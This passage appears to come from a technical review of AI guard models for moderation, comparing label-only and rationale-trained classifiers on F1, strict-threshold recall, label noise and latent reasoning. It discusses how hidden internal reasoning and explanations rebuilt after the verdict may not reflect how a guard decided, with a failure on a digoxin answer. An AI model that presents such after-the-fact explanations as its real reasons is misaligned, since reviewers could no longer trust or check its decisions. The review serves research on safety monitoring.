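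### Whether the chain decides anything

The LeanGuard team explains its result by arguing that the student forms a verdict when it reads the conversation and then writes a chain of reasoning to justify it. In the team's notation, the student has a first-glance verdict $\hat{y}_0$, writes a rationale that depends on it, and then gives a final verdict $\hat{y}$. If

$$\Pr[\hat{y} = \hat{y}_0] \geq 1 - \epsilon,$$

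the chain can correct a wrong first impression on at most a share $\epsilon$ of the inputs.

To estimate $\epsilon$, the team had the student generate several new chains for each input and took a majority vote of their verdicts. The majority verdict differed from the original on 5.08% of inputs.

This measures whether different chains lead to the same verdict, which is not quite the quantity in the formula. Someone who multiplies 17 by 24 on paper ten times will get 408 almost every time, but the working still produces the answer. Similarly, a student that always looks for a quotation and then checks why the author repeats it would rarely change its verdict, even if it couldn't judge the post without those steps. Estimating $\epsilon$ would require comparing the student's verdict before any reasoning with its verdict after.

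GuardReasoner's training also makes a low rate likely, because the preference stage takes the items on which the student's verdicts vary and trains the student to consistently give the correct one. A rate of 5% isn't negligible when the disputed gains are a point or two. If a chain corrected mistakes on 5% of inputs and introduced none, the improvement would be larger than almost any in the comparisons so far.

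The other evidence comes from a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. The team trained it to recognise a harmful verdict from the student's activity at the point where the student gives the verdict, then applied it near the start and in the middle of the chain. The probe's confidence in the harmful class was about 0.67 both early in the chain and at the verdict.

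The probe is better evidence than the resampling because it measures the student's internal state before most of the rationale exists. It shows that information about harm is available early. But an average can stay flat while individual cases move in opposite directions, and 0.67 is far from certainty. A mention of a weapon might also activate the features that the probe uses, whatever label the student eventually gives.

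Intervening on the rationales would better show whether they affect the verdicts. Researchers could stop the student after a few words and force a verdict, or replace a step in the rationale with its opposite and see whether the verdict changes. Sreedhar and colleagues came close to the first test with their dual-mode students. On the tax-advice policy, Gemma did much worse when it wrote a rationale first, so its rationales were changing verdicts, mostly for the worse.

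### What a rationale adds to the label

The LeanGuard team supports its explanation with an argument from information theory. Let $X$ be the conversation, $Y$ the correct label and $R$ the rationale that the student writes. The student produces $R$ from $X$ alone, so anyone who already has $X$ learns nothing more about $Y$ by reading $R$:

$$I(Y; R \mid X) = H(Y \mid X) - H(Y \mid X, R) = 0.$$

$I$ is mutual information, the reduction in uncertainty about one quantity from learning another. The equation is correct, but it holds for any intermediate working that uses only the input. The steps of a long multiplication add no information about the product, because the two numbers already determine it, but people write them down because they can't do the whole calculation at once. A small model may need to write for the same reason, so the equation doesn't prove that its rationale is useless.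 The team relies on its measurements to show that.

The argument also concerns only the student's own rationales, written after deployment. During training, the rationale comes from a teacher that may know things the student doesn't. Let $F$ stand for the rule that the annotators follow, which the student is trying to learn. The chain rule for mutual information gives

$$I(F; Y, R \mid X) = I(F; Y \mid X) + I(F; R \mid X, Y),$$

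where $R$ is now the teacher's rationale. The last term is what the rationale tells the student about the rule once the student has seen the label. It is above zero for the report of the insult on the bus if the rationale cites the policy's exception, because the label alone fits other rules too.

*Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* (2026) relies on this possible benefit. Its guard model learns from written rationales early in training but doesn't write them once deployed. The paper cites GuardReasoner and ThinkGuard, among other work, for the claim that rationales give richer supervision than labels alone, but the strength of GuardReasoner's evidence for that claim depends on the quality of its control.

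GPT-4o's rationales may not have contained much information about $F$. GPT-4o was given the labels but not the annotators' guidelines, so it had to supply reasons from its own idea of harm. Where that idea differs from the guidelines, a rationale gives the student GPT-4o's reasons for a label that the annotators chose for different ones. Mutual information can't be negative, but a student can still do worse if it learns a mistaken reason as if it were the rule.

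The LeanGuard comparison doesn't isolate the value of the teacher's rationales either, because the rationale-trained Llama also writes a rationale before giving its verdict. Training on rationales might have raised its accuracy by a point, only for writing them first to lower it by the same amount. For now, the result shows only that, on this corpus, a 1-billion-parameter student that learns rationales and writes them is no more accurate than one that does neither.

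The corpus may also have so many labels that rationales add little. LeanGuard's encoder scored 81.43 when trained on a quarter of the data, about 32,000 items, and 83.04 when trained on all of it.

### Corrupted labels

The LeanGuard team also claims that its encoder is robust to errors in the training labels. To test this, the team flipped a random share of the labels and retrained the encoder and the label-only T5 student.

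| Labels reversed | LeanGuard encoder | T5-base, labels only |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.04 | 80.02 |
| 10% | 82.16 | 78.68 |
| 20% | 81.54 | 76.99 |
| 30% | 80.56 | 75.43 |

The encoder lost only 2.5 points when almost a third of its labels were wrong. With 10% of the labels reversed, it scored slightly higher than GuardReasoner 1B, which got 82.05 in the team's tests after training on the original labels.

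However, the test has no rationale-trained student with corrupted labels, so it can't show which kind of training tolerates mistakes better. The team argues that a reasoning guard would learn the errors and generate reasoning to justify them, but it deduces this from its claim that the reasoning only justifies the model's initial judgment. A direct test would train a student on new rationales written by GPT-4o for the reversed labels. Since GPT-4o had to agree with any label it received, it would produce thousands of arguments for wrong verdicts. Those could do more damage than wrong labels alone, which would strengthen the team's case, but this table doesn't measure that damage.

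Random reversals are also easier to overcome than the mistakes that real annotators and teachers make. If a tenth of all labels are wrong at random, most reports of abuse still have the right label, and the student can learn from that majority. A teacher that misunderstands the exception for quotations might have an overall error rate of only 1% but mislabel most of these reports, leaving the student without a correct majority to learn from.

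The team argues that ordinary improvements in training matter more than reasoning, but its evidence is mixed. A longer training run raised the encoder's score to 83.37, but label smoothing, which discourages extreme confidence, left it at 82.88. A loss function designed to tolerate wrong labels lowered it to 81.83, slightly below GuardReasoner 1B's score.

### Where reasoning should help

LeanGuard suggests that current benchmarks may be too easy for reasoning to help, but it doesn't claim that reasoning is useless for every kind of moderation. A linear classifier on the encoder's internal representation separates harmful from harmless items with an AUC of 0.926, and the first 512 tokens of a conversation are enough to match GuardReasoner 1B. Most of these items need a quick judgment about harm, with few reasoning steps.

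The team expects reasoning to help when a policy takes several steps to apply, combines rules or requires the classifier to look something up. The exception for reported insults is a small example. Sreedhar and colleagues' gain on custom policies fits this prediction, though it came mostly from 200 prompts. The team also says a single quick judgment may not be enough for moderation in several languages, or of images and text together.

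It accepts that operators may want rationales for audits, and suggests pairing the encoder with an explanation that takes little compute and is written only on request. This would save a lot of computation. But the encoder can't generate text, so another model would have to explain a verdict it didn't make, and its explanation might not reflect how the encoder reached that verdict.

The team's remaining argument for labels is that an encoder takes less work to retrain when a policy changes, because it doesn't need new rationales. That is true if the alternative is GuardReasoner, whose definition of harm is also built in. Both would still need new labels, and relabeling even a quarter of the corpus under the new policy would mean judging about 32,000 conversations again.

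## Apple's test at low false-positive rates

The F1 scores for GuardReasoner and LeanGuard measure each model's ordinary verdicts, but an operator who wants to raise the threshold needs a score for each message. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025), a study done at Apple, tests how writing a rationale affects that score.

### One student in two modes

The researchers trained Llama-3-8B on GuardReasoner's data and tested it on nine sets of prompts and responses, once with a rationale before the verdict and once with the verdict alone. Their appendix describes a single training run for this safety model, in which every item came with a rationale. The verdicts without rationales therefore came from the same rationale-trained model with its reasoning switched off, and the test included no model trained on labels alone.

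To get a direct score, they started the student's answer for it, up to the point where the verdict belongs, and read the probabilities of "Safe" and "Unsafe" as the next word. In the other mode, they let the student finish its rationale first. The score is

$$s = \frac{P(\text{unsafe} \mid x, r)}{P(\text{unsafe} \mid x, r) + P(\text{safe} \mid x, r)},$$

where $x$ is the message and $r$ is the rationale, which is empty when the student answers directly. The table gives averages in percent, with the untrained Llama for comparison.

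| Llama-3-8B | Accuracy | Recall at 1% false positives | At 3% | At 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, writing | 77.7 | 29.5 | 44.2 | 55.1 |
| Untrained, direct | 80.0 | 31.8 | 49.3 | 57.4 |
| Trained, writing | 80.6 | 13.8 | 32.2 | 46.0 |
| Trained, direct | 76.9 | 40.0 | 54.8 | 62.6 |

Writing a rationale raised the trained student's accuracy by 3.7 points but cut its recall at a 1% false-positive rate by about two thirds. The student's recall fell on all nine test sets. Recall also fell for all eight untrained models, which ranged from 1 to 32 billion parameters.

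Much of the gain in accuracy may come from the choice of threshold. A message counts as flagged in the accuracy figures if its score is above 0.5, a poor cut-off for some of the scores produced without rationales. On OpenAI Moderation, the student's accuracy was 81.4% with rationales and 66.6% without, but its AUC was higher without them (0.950 compared with 0.921). The scores produced without rationales ranked the messages better, so a different threshold would probably have recovered at least some of the lost accuracy. AUC was higher without rationales on eight of the nine test sets.

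### A million messages

Suppose a platform receives a million messages and 1% of them are harmful. A 1% false-positive rate on the 990,000 harmless messages gives 9,900 false alarms. With a recall of 13.8%, the student that writes rationales catches 1,380 of the 10,000 harmful messages, or about one for every seven false alarms. When the same student answers directly, it catches 4,000, or about two for every five false alarms.

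At its default threshold, the student that writes rationales would catch about 7,700 harmful messages but also flag 15.3% of the harmless ones, or more than 151,000 messages.

These figures are only a rough guide to the recall a real platform would get, because they are averages over test sets that each had their own threshold. An operator would probably have to choose one threshold in advance for all traffic.

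### From 9% to 99%

After writing a rationale, the student gave most items a score below 0.1 or above 0.9. Its scores fell between 0.3 and 0.7 more often when it scored items without a rationale. If many harmless messages score 0.99, the operator can avoid flagging them only by setting the threshold so high that most harmful messages are missed too. At a 1% false-positive rate, the trained student's recall with rationales was zero on both HarmBench and XSTest, compared with 21.2% on HarmBench and 78.2% on XSTest without them.

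To see how this happens, the researchers interrupted models after each token of a rationale and asked for a verdict. In one example, the untrained Llama initially gave a safe ToxicChat message a 9% chance of being unsafe, but by the end of the rationale it gave 99%.

Apple's researchers repeated this for many false alarms, including the trained student's, and the average score also rose over the course of the rationale. But this average covers only harmless messages that the model ended up flagging, so it was bound to finish high. It doesn't show that rationales usually make the model more likely to flag harmless messages.

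Writing rationales often reduces false alarms at the default threshold. When the untrained Llama answered directly, it wrongly flagged 1,095 harmless items. When it wrote rationales, it corrected 705 of these mistakes and made 63 new ones, leaving 453 false alarms. Rationales can still reduce recall at a strict threshold, because the remaining false alarms have such high scores. The changed verdicts also show that a rationale can do more than justify a first impression, at least in an untrained model.

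Training on GuardReasoner's data seems to make the polarisation worse, since recall with rationales fell from 29.5% to 13.8%. This is likely because GPT-4o was given the label before writing each rationale. The rationale therefore makes the label almost certain, and the student's loss is lowest when it gives that label a probability close to 1. A label-only student predicts from the message alone, so if annotators would call 60% of similar messages harmful, its loss is lowest when it gives the harmful label a probability of 0.6.

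The two probabilities are related by

$$P(\text{unsafe} \mid x) = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\, P(\text{unsafe} \mid x, r).$$

A score computed after one rationale uses a single term of this sum. A student might give the post reporting the insult on the bus a score of 0.01 after a rationale that mentions the policy's exception for quotations, and 0.99 after one that doesn't. Its uncertainty about the post affects which rationale it writes, so a single score doesn't show it. Averaging the scores from several rationales would recover some of that uncertainty, but would take several times as much compute.

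### The missing label-only student

The gap between 13.8% and 40.0% comes from writing rationales at run time. It isn't evidence against training on rationales, because the student that scored 40.0% was also trained on them. Training raised recall from 31.8% to 40.0% when the model answered directly, but the student learned from labels and rationales together, so the labels alone may explain the gain. The student was also never trained to answer directly, and one that was might have scored higher.

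A study of search ranking includes the control that Apple's study lacks. In *Don't "Overthink" Passage Reranking*, Jedidi, Chuang and colleagues (2025) trained models to judge whether a passage answers a query, then ranked passages by the probability the model gave to "true". One student learned from labels alone and another from the same labels with DeepSeek-R1's rationales. They tested the second student both with its reasoning and with that reasoning replaced by a stock sentence saying it had finished thinking. The table gives NDCG@10, which measures how well a model orders its top ten results, on ordinary web searches (MS MARCO) and on queries that require reasoning (BRIGHT).

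| Student size and test | Labels only | Rationale-trained, direct | Rationale-trained, writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, MS MARCO | 61.3 | 56.7 | 55.9 |
| 3B, MS MARCO | 61.5 | 58.3 | 57.8 |
| 7B, MS MARCO | 62.4 | 58.8 | 57.4 |
| 1.5B, BRIGHT | 19.0 | 11.6 | 15.6 |
| 3B, BRIGHT | 24.6 | 23.4 | 23.6 |
| 7B, BRIGHT | 31.0 | 30.8 | 27.8 |

The label-only student did best in every row. The 7B student did better on both tests with reasoning off, although its yes-or-no verdicts were usually more accurate with reasoning on. Apple found the same trade-off. The student gave 21.4% of passages a score between 0.1 and 0.9 with reasoning off, but almost none with reasoning on.

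On MS MARCO, training on rationales lowered the students' scores by three to five points even when they answered directly. But like Apple's student, they had never been trained to answer that way. In *Beyond Polarization*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by training an 8-billion-parameter student to give its verdict, then a rationale, then the verdict again. When its first verdict was used for ranking, the student scored 72.7 and 69.2 on two sets of web searches and 22.0 on BRIGHT, compared with 71.2, 69.1 and 23.5 for their label-only student. Gaps this small could easily be chance, so training on rationales made no clear difference when the verdict came first, as it does in ThinkGuard.

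When its second verdict was used for ranking, the same student scored only 68.2, 66.0 and 19.5. Chen and colleagues conclude that passing a judgment through text loses the fine distinctions needed for ranking. However, the student could see its first verdict when it gave the second, and copying the first would also push the ranking score towards 0 or 1.

Search ranking is an imperfect proxy for moderation because a good ranking has to reflect degrees of relevance, while a moderator mainly needs the clearly harmful messages to rank highest. Nobody has yet run the three-way comparison on a guard model at a strict false-positive rate.

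### LeanGuard's recall

*Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026), which introduced LeanGuard, reports a similar gap. At 1% false positives, the label-only encoder caught 44.8% of harmful items and the reasoning guard caught 10.1%. As with the two models' F1 scores, we can't attribute the gap to the absence of rationales alone. The label-only Llama from the same paper would be a much better comparison, but Na gives strict-threshold results only for the encoder and the reasoning guard. Apple's result came from one set of weights, so it suggests that writing rationales at run time can produce most of a gap this size.

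Na points out that rescaling the reasoning guard's scores wouldn't help. Recall at a fixed false-positive rate depends only on the order of the scores, which rescaling doesn't change. But if software rounds many scores to exactly 1, their order is lost, and reading the model's raw outputs at higher precision might restore some of it.

Na's next study, *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), examined a version of GuardReasoner that also reads images. Almost all of its scores (99.8%) were at 0 or 1, and rounding could matter a great deal for scores this extreme. At 1% false positives, the model kept only about a tenth of its recall. Averaging over several rationales would probably help little, because two rationales for the same text led to the same verdict 97.5% of the time.

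A smoother score doesn't guarantee few false alarms, though. Na's own label-only guard, ResponseGuard, can stop a chatbot's answer partway through. At a threshold chosen to stop harmful answers early, it also interrupted 28.5% of harmless ones.

### Combining the two scores

Apple's main remedy is to run the model in both modes and average the scores:

$$s_{\text{combined}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(s_{\text{direct}} + s_{\text{written}}).$$

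If the written score is always close to 0 or 1, this average ranks every message judged unsafe in the rationale above every message judged safe, and orders the messages within each group by their direct scores. A message then passes a strict threshold only if it is judged unsafe in the rationale and also has a high direct score.

The table gives average recall at 1% false positives on the safety tests for five untrained models.

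| Model | Writing | Direct | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 3.5 | 21.7 | 20.0 |
| Llama 8B | 29.5 | 31.8 | 31.9 |
| Qwen 7B | 21.7 | 33.5 | 34.3 |
| Qwen 14B | 30.4 | 32.6 | 33.9 |
| Qwen 32B | 24.1 | 36.1 | 33.0 |

Combining the scores recovers nearly all of the recall lost to rationales, but it barely improves on answering directly and does worse for two of the models. It was the most accurate of the three methods for three models and within a point of the best for the other two. An operator who needs a strict threshold would have to generate a rationale for every message with almost no benefit. The student trained on GuardReasoner's data lost the most recall of any Llama or Qwen2.5 model of its size or larger, but Chegini and colleagues didn't report its combined safety scores.

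The remedy worked much better on one of their tests for hallucination, in which a model checks whether the documents supplied with an answer support it. On CovidQA, a set of questions about Covid-19, the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model QwQ had a recall of 26.6% when it answered directly, 70.6% when it reasoned first and 79.2% with the scores combined. Reasoning helped here because it produced very few false alarms, 2.4% at the default threshold. Chegini and colleagues changed "can hurt recall" in the title to "hurts recall" when they published the paper at a conference in March 2026, but CovidQA is a clear exception.

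### Other ways of scoring

A simpler remedy is to tell the model to answer "unsafe" only if it is, say, 90% certain. On ToxicChat, that instruction raised QwQ's recall with reasoning from 21.5% to 40.1%. The instruction improved direct answers less, but direct answers still did better overall.

Asking the model to state its confidence as a number from 0 to 100 worked badly. With this method, QwQ's average recall at 1% false positives was 15.5% with reasoning and 10.0% without. Using the probabilities of the verdict words under the same prompt raised these figures to 16.8% and 30.6%. Models tend to repeat a few round numbers, so many messages get the same score and the operator has few thresholds to choose from.

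Chen and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward their search students for correct verdicts after reasoning. This raised their accuracy to that of students trained on labels alone in eight of nine comparisons, but they still ranked passages worse in all nine. Labels on a five-point scale helped both the students that reasoned and those that didn't rank passages better, so the gap remained.

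A graded scale may still help an operator who has no training budget. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) compared two ways of scoring text with a language model, which were to take the most probable grade or to average all the grades, weighted by their probabilities. The average was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases. When models used the average to score answers singly or in pairs, they did better without reasoning in 30 of 40 cases.

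## Guards trained on rationales that they do not write out

Writing a rationale before every verdict is slow, and in Apple's tests it also lowered recall at strict thresholds. If rationales mainly help in training, a developer could use them there and drop them at run time. ThinkGuard allows this because it gives its verdict first, and NVIDIA's dual-mode students can answer directly. The developers of three guard models from 2026, CoLaGuard, DT-Guard and LR-Guard, designed their whole training process around dropping the rationales at run time. All three teams report F1, so we can't tell from their results whether these models also avoid the loss of recall at strict thresholds.

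### CoLaGuard: replacing the rationale step by step

CoLaGuard, the guard model in *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning*, begins as a copy of GuardReasoner. Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters first learn to write GuardReasoner's rationales and its labels for the prompt and the response.

Later stages gradually remove the written rationale. The first replaces the opening step of every rationale with an internal step, in which the student writes no words and instead feeds its hidden state (the list of numbers from which it would have chosen the next word) back in as its next input. Each further stage replaces one more written step, up to a total of six, which is enough to replace about 80% of the rationales in full. A final stage deletes any text left in the longer ones.

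The objective at stage $k$ is the usual next-token loss on whatever text remains:

$$\mathcal{L}_k = -\sum_{t \in M_k} \log P(q_t \mid q_{<t}).$$

Here $q$ is the whole training sequence, and $M_k$ contains the positions of the remaining rationale steps and the labels. The student has no target for the internal steps. Training improves them only insofar as they help predict the text that follows, which by the last stage is just the labels.

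A language model expects words as input, and a hidden state looks different from a word. CoLaGuard therefore mixes the hidden state $h$ with an average of the word inputs $e(v)$, weighted by how likely the student thinks each word is to come next:

$$\alpha\, h_{t-1} + (1-\alpha)\sum_{v} P(v \mid h_{t-1})\, e(v).$$

The weight $\alpha$ falls from 1 to 0.6 during training. A version that fed back only the hidden state scored 81.82, compared with 83.78 for CoLaGuard. In that version, the internal states for harmful and harmless items were already separate at the first step and hardly changed afterward, much as Na's account of a first-glance verdict would predict. CoLaGuard's states separated more gradually.

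CoLaGuard's score of 83.78 is an average F1 over five tests on prompts and five on responses. A GuardReasoner model of the same size, without the preference training, scored 83.77, so CoLaGuard's internal steps replaced the written ones without lowering F1. CoLaGuard took 0.34 seconds per item, compared with 4.4 seconds for GuardReasoner.

The CoLaGuard team didn't train a label-only student on the same base and data, so it is unclear whether the rationales produced that accuracy. The team's example of a guard that doesn't reason is Llama Guard 3, which scored 8.2 points lower. But WildGuard doesn't reason either, and it averages 82.5 on the same ten tests, only 1.3 points behind CoLaGuard. Na found that a small Llama did equally well on this corpus with and without rationales, so a label-only student might match CoLaGuard.

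CoLaGuard's F1 fell to 80.92 when the team cut off its internal steps at run time. This test is not a label-only control, because the model's weights still came from training on rationales and it had never been trained to answer without internal steps. The drop shows that the finished model needs those steps, but a student trained from the start to answer without them might not.

### Extra steps or extra rationales

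Liu and colleagues released REALGUARD in August 2026. It uses the same corpus and a similar method, with one internal step for each of GuardReasoner's three tasks. Its developers did train several controls, all of which start from finished GuardReasoner models. The table gives F1 averaged over the three tasks.

| Further training | 1B | 3B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.67 | 82.52 | 83.95 |
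| Labels only | 81.50 | 82.98 | 82.95 |
| Written rationales | 82.04 | 82.78 | 83.61 |
| Internal steps, labels only | 82.18 | 84.03 | 83.97 |
| Internal steps replacing rationales in stages | 82.69 | 84.41 | 85.02 |

Since GuardReasoner had already learned from rationales, none of these is a true label-only student, but the last two rows differ only in whether the new training included rationale text. Training with internal steps but no rationale text beat plain label training by 0.7 to 1.1 points, and adding the rationales gained a further 0.4 to 1.1. So roughly half of REALGUARD's advantage over label training may come from the student's extra computation before its verdict rather than from the rationales.

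These results come from single runs, though the full REALGUARD's average varied by only 0.1 to 0.2 points between runs. For the two smaller models, about 70% of the lead over label training comes from refusal detection, where GuardReasoner's own label-only students scored strangely low.

### DT-Guard and its label-only control

The clearest controlled comparison is in *DT-Guard*, by Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. They trained some students on labels alone and others with rationales, all from the same base model, Qwen3-4B, and on the same 811,897 items.

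The teacher, GLM-5.1, wrote its reasoning for each item, then classified the intent as normal, risky or an attack, then chose a category of harm, and finally decided whether the item was safe. The team compared that decision with the dataset's original label. If the two differed, the teacher judged the item three more times. Experts reviewed the items on which it consistently contradicted the original label, and items on which its decisions varied were labeled "borderline". The comparison makes sense only if the teacher was not given the original label, so these rationales appear to be answer-blind.

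The student learned from a mixture of items with and without rationales. It then classified every training item three times. Items it misclassified all three times went into a second round of ordinary training, with the teacher's reasoning included. Items it classified correctly only once or twice went into preference training like GuardReasoner's.

The second round uses the items that GuardReasoner's preference training has to skip. A student that flags every quoted insult would at least be trained on a correct answer for the passenger's report from the bus. This would help with other quotations only if the teacher's reasoning mentions the exception.

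The table gives average F1 on ten prompt benchmarks and seven response benchmarks. Every student outputs only an intent, a category and a verdict, except the one in the first row, which doesn't output an intent.

| Training | Prompts | Responses | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels without intent | 0.855 | 0.847 | 0.851 |
| Labels with intent | 0.863 | 0.848 | 0.856 |
| Rationales for every item | 0.831 | 0.824 | 0.828 |
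| Rationales for a random half | 0.840 | 0.839 | 0.840 |
| Rationales for all borderline items and half the rest | 0.859 | 0.860 | 0.860 |
| The same, then training on failed items | 0.865 | 0.863 | 0.864 |
| The same, then preference training | 0.886 | 0.870 | 0.878 |

The proper control is the student trained on labels with intent, which scored 0.856. Training with rationales for every item lowered that score by 2.8 points. The best way of distributing the rationales scored 0.4 points above the control, with a small loss on prompts and a gain on responses.

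The finished model leads the control by 2.2 points. Training on failed items added 0.4 points of that lead and preference training added 1.4, so most of it came after the initial training on rationales. Both later stages also use text that contains reasoning, so the rationales could have contributed there too. But a label-only student can also retrain on its mistakes, and the DT-Guard team didn't test that. The team concludes that a guard can internalise reasoning supervision, but its table better supports the value of training on hard items.

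Training on labels alone had also closed most of the gap with larger models. Qwen3Guard, an 8-billion-parameter guard from Alibaba, averaged 0.858 on these benchmarks, almost the same as the 4-billion-parameter label-only control.

The team attributes the loss from full rationales to mismatched formats, because the student always reasoned first in training but had to answer directly when tested. That is plausible, and Apple's student faced the same mismatch. But it explains the random-half result less well, because that student had practised direct answers on hundreds of thousands of items and still did worse than the control. NVIDIA's dual-mode Llama, by contrast, beat its control by 1.5 points on standard benchmarks.

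HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, accounts for more than half of the fall on prompts in both cases. Its F1 was 0.995 with labels alone, 0.805 with full rationales, 0.866 with rationales for a random half, and 0.998 when all borderline items had rationales. Borderline items make up 5.5% of the corpus, so if half of them already had rationales, the last recipe changed fewer than 3% of the training items. It is hard to see why such a small change would raise the overall average by two points when the other half of the corpus made no such difference. Chance variation between training runs may be part of the reason, and the team reports only one run of each recipe.

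### ARBITER: a case for each verdict

Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026) present LR-Guard in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*. Its teacher, ARBITER, is unusual because it is no larger than the student; both are versions of Llama-3.1-8B. The same team introduced ARBITER three months earlier in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026).

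The team made ARBITER's training data by giving the untrained Llama each prompt without its label. The model wrote the best case for "safe" and the best case for "unsafe", each in up to 24 tokens, and a comparison in up to 40. The team then appended the correct verdict and, for unsafe prompts, a list of the offending phrases, and trained the same Llama on the result.

This format suits the report of the insult on the bus because it requires both the attack and the innocent reason for quoting it. But the untrained Llama's comparison sometimes favours the wrong side and is still followed by the correct verdict, so ARBITER can learn to argue for one verdict and give the other. Two annotators checked 200 of ARBITER's outputs and found that the comparison agreed with ARBITER's verdict in about 85% and with the correct label in about 80%. In some of the mismatches, the comparison may not have reached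 a decision.

Islam and colleagues trained controls on the same base model and data. They used three training sets (Aegis 2.0, WildGuardMix and ToxicChat) and tested every student on all three. The table averages the nine resulting F1 scores. The standard loss pools all tokens, while the balanced loss averages separately over the label, phrase, reasoning and formatting tokens and gives the reasoning a low weight.

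| Reasoning before the verdict | Standard loss | Balanced loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.3 | – |
| One line of reasoning | 69.7 | 78.9 |
| Both cases and a comparison | 73.4 | 79.9 |

Learning to reason made the student five to nine points worse with the standard loss but slightly better with the balanced loss. Shi and colleagues found the same thing on other tasks, and here too the loss mattered much more than the kind of rationale.

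The comparison lacks a control group trained without reasoning but with the balanced loss. Students without reasoning still write formatting and phrases around the label, so the balanced loss could help them too. Their 1.6-point deficit may be partly or wholly due to the loss, and this control would show how much.

### LR-Guard: moving both cases inside

LR-Guard replaces the two written cases and the written comparison with 32 slots after the prompt, eight for each case and 16 for the comparison. Each slot is an artificial word whose meaning the student learns in training. LR-Guard processes all 32 slots in a single pass, whereas CoLaGuard has to compute its internal steps one after another. LR-Guard then writes its verdict and any offending phrases.

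Training takes place in one stage. It leaves Llama's own weights alone and adjusts the slots and two adapters, one for judging and one for rebuilding rationales. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{i}\big[1 - \cos(h_i, z_i)\big] + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\text{teacher}} \,\|\, p_{\text{student}}\big) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{verdict}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{rebuild}}.$$

The sum runs over the two cases and the comparison. For each, $h_i$ summarises ARBITER's hidden states while it writes that part, and $z_i$ summarises the student's slots. The term shrinks as $h_i$ and $z_i$ become closer in direction. The second term pulls the student's probabilities for "safe" and "unsafe" towards ARBITER's. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{verdict}}$ trains the student on the correct answer, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{rebuild}}$ trains the other adapter to reproduce ARBITER's text.

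When ARBITER gets an item wrong, the student's training leaves out ARBITER's probabilities and comparison for that item and gives ARBITER's two cases a quarter of their usual weight. This filter removes more of the teacher's mistakes than ARBITER's own training did, although the loss for rebuilding the text still covers every item.

LR-Guard beat ARBITER in six of the nine combinations of training set and test set. Its scores ranged from 1.4 points above ARBITER's to 1.4 points below, and the team reports averages of 79.8 for LR-Guard and 79.6 for ARBITER. Each score is a mean of three runs with standard deviations of up to about a point, so LR-Guard is more fairly described as equal to its teacher than as better.

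Islam and colleagues didn't train a label-only version of LR-Guard. ARBITER's control without reasoning averaged 1.5 points lower than ARBITER, but it also lacked the balanced loss, the extra slots and the teacher's probabilities, any of which could explain the difference. WildGuard, trained on the labels in WildGuardMix, scored 81.9 on Aegis 2.0 and 88.9 on WildGuardMix. The LR-Guard trained on WildGuardMix scored 82.3 and 88.9 on the same benchmarks.

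How much faster LR-Guard is depends on the comparison. On one prompt at a time, it took 0.51 seconds and ARBITER took 9.8, a 19.4-fold difference. But ARBITER is a slow baseline. In the CoLaGuard team's test, GuardReasoner wrote about three times as much text in less than half the time on the same kind of processor. With 50 prompts at once, the difference between LR-Guard and ARBITER fell to 10.9-fold, and LR-Guard took 61 milliseconds per prompt. A guard without reasoning took 67 milliseconds in what appears to be the same setting, so LR-Guard takes about as long as ordinary classification.

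### Rationales rebuilt on request

When a guard doesn't write out its rationales, people can't check them for flaws. The CoLaGuard team acknowledges that its model may inherit biases from the teacher's reasoning and that hiding the reasoning may make those biases harder to detect. With LR-Guard, an operator can switch on the rebuilding adapter after the verdict to turn the slots back into readable text.

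The rebuilt text is close in meaning to ARBITER's, with a similarity score of 0.83 to 0.89 out of 1. One annotator checked 100 examples and found that all three parts kept the teacher's meaning in 72 of them. The rebuilt comparison agreed with LR-Guard's verdict in 85 of the 100, so a moderator who requested explanations would get one that doesn't support the decision about one time in seven.

A reconstruction's resemblance to the original rationale also doesn't show whether the policy was followed. ARBITER's rationales came from an untrained Llama that was given a one-sentence definition of "unsafe" and no policy. If ARBITER's rationale had been that the bus post was safe because it was calm, a perfect reconstruction would give the same reason.

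Resemblance also does not show that the rationale produced the verdict. The rebuilding adapter can read the original prompt as well as the slots, so it could write a plausible explanation from the prompt alone. The REALGUARD team tested this with its own system, in which a separate small model writes explanations on request. A language model judged 86% to 88% of the explanations acceptable when the small model could see the guard's internal states, and 84% when it could see only the conversation. The small model could therefore write mostly acceptable explanations without seeing how the guard reached its verdict.

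In one of REALGUARD's failures, a user asks whether digoxin, a heart drug, is fatal, and the chatbot answers that it isn't, although an overdose can kill. The guard labels the answer harmless, with the explanation that it "provides factual information without any negative implications". A reviewer in a hurry would probably accept this explanation and miss the error.

Islam and colleagues tested whether LR-Guard's slots affect its verdicts by replacing the slots' hidden states with those from another prompt that LR-Guard had judged correctly. States from a prompt with the opposite label generally lowered its confidence in the correct verdict, so the slots do influence the decision. States from a prompt with the same label raised that confidence on average. This is odd if the slots hold reasons specific to each prompt, because the reasons for blocking a bomb recipe shouldn't support blocking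 a slur. The slots may mostly carry the label, and the rebuilding adapter may fill in the reasons from the prompt.

The phrases that the guard lists with an unsafe verdict have somewhat better support. When the team deleted all the listed phrases from Aegis 2.0 prompts, an ARBITER trained on that dataset gave "unsafe" a probability of 0.19, down from 0.99. But deleting an insult also makes a prompt less harmful, so any competent classifier would respond this way. The format also leaves no room for exceptions, because the only explanation it allows for a safe verdict is "safe prompt".

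### Internal steps and a changing policy

CoLaGuard, DT-Guard and LR-Guard learn a fixed definition of harm. In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) applied internal steps to a 4-billion-parameter guard that instead receives a list of rules with each item. It uses four internal steps for the user's intent and six for the rules, then names the rule that the item breaks. The teacher, Qwen3-32B, was given the correct verdict when it wrote the rationales.

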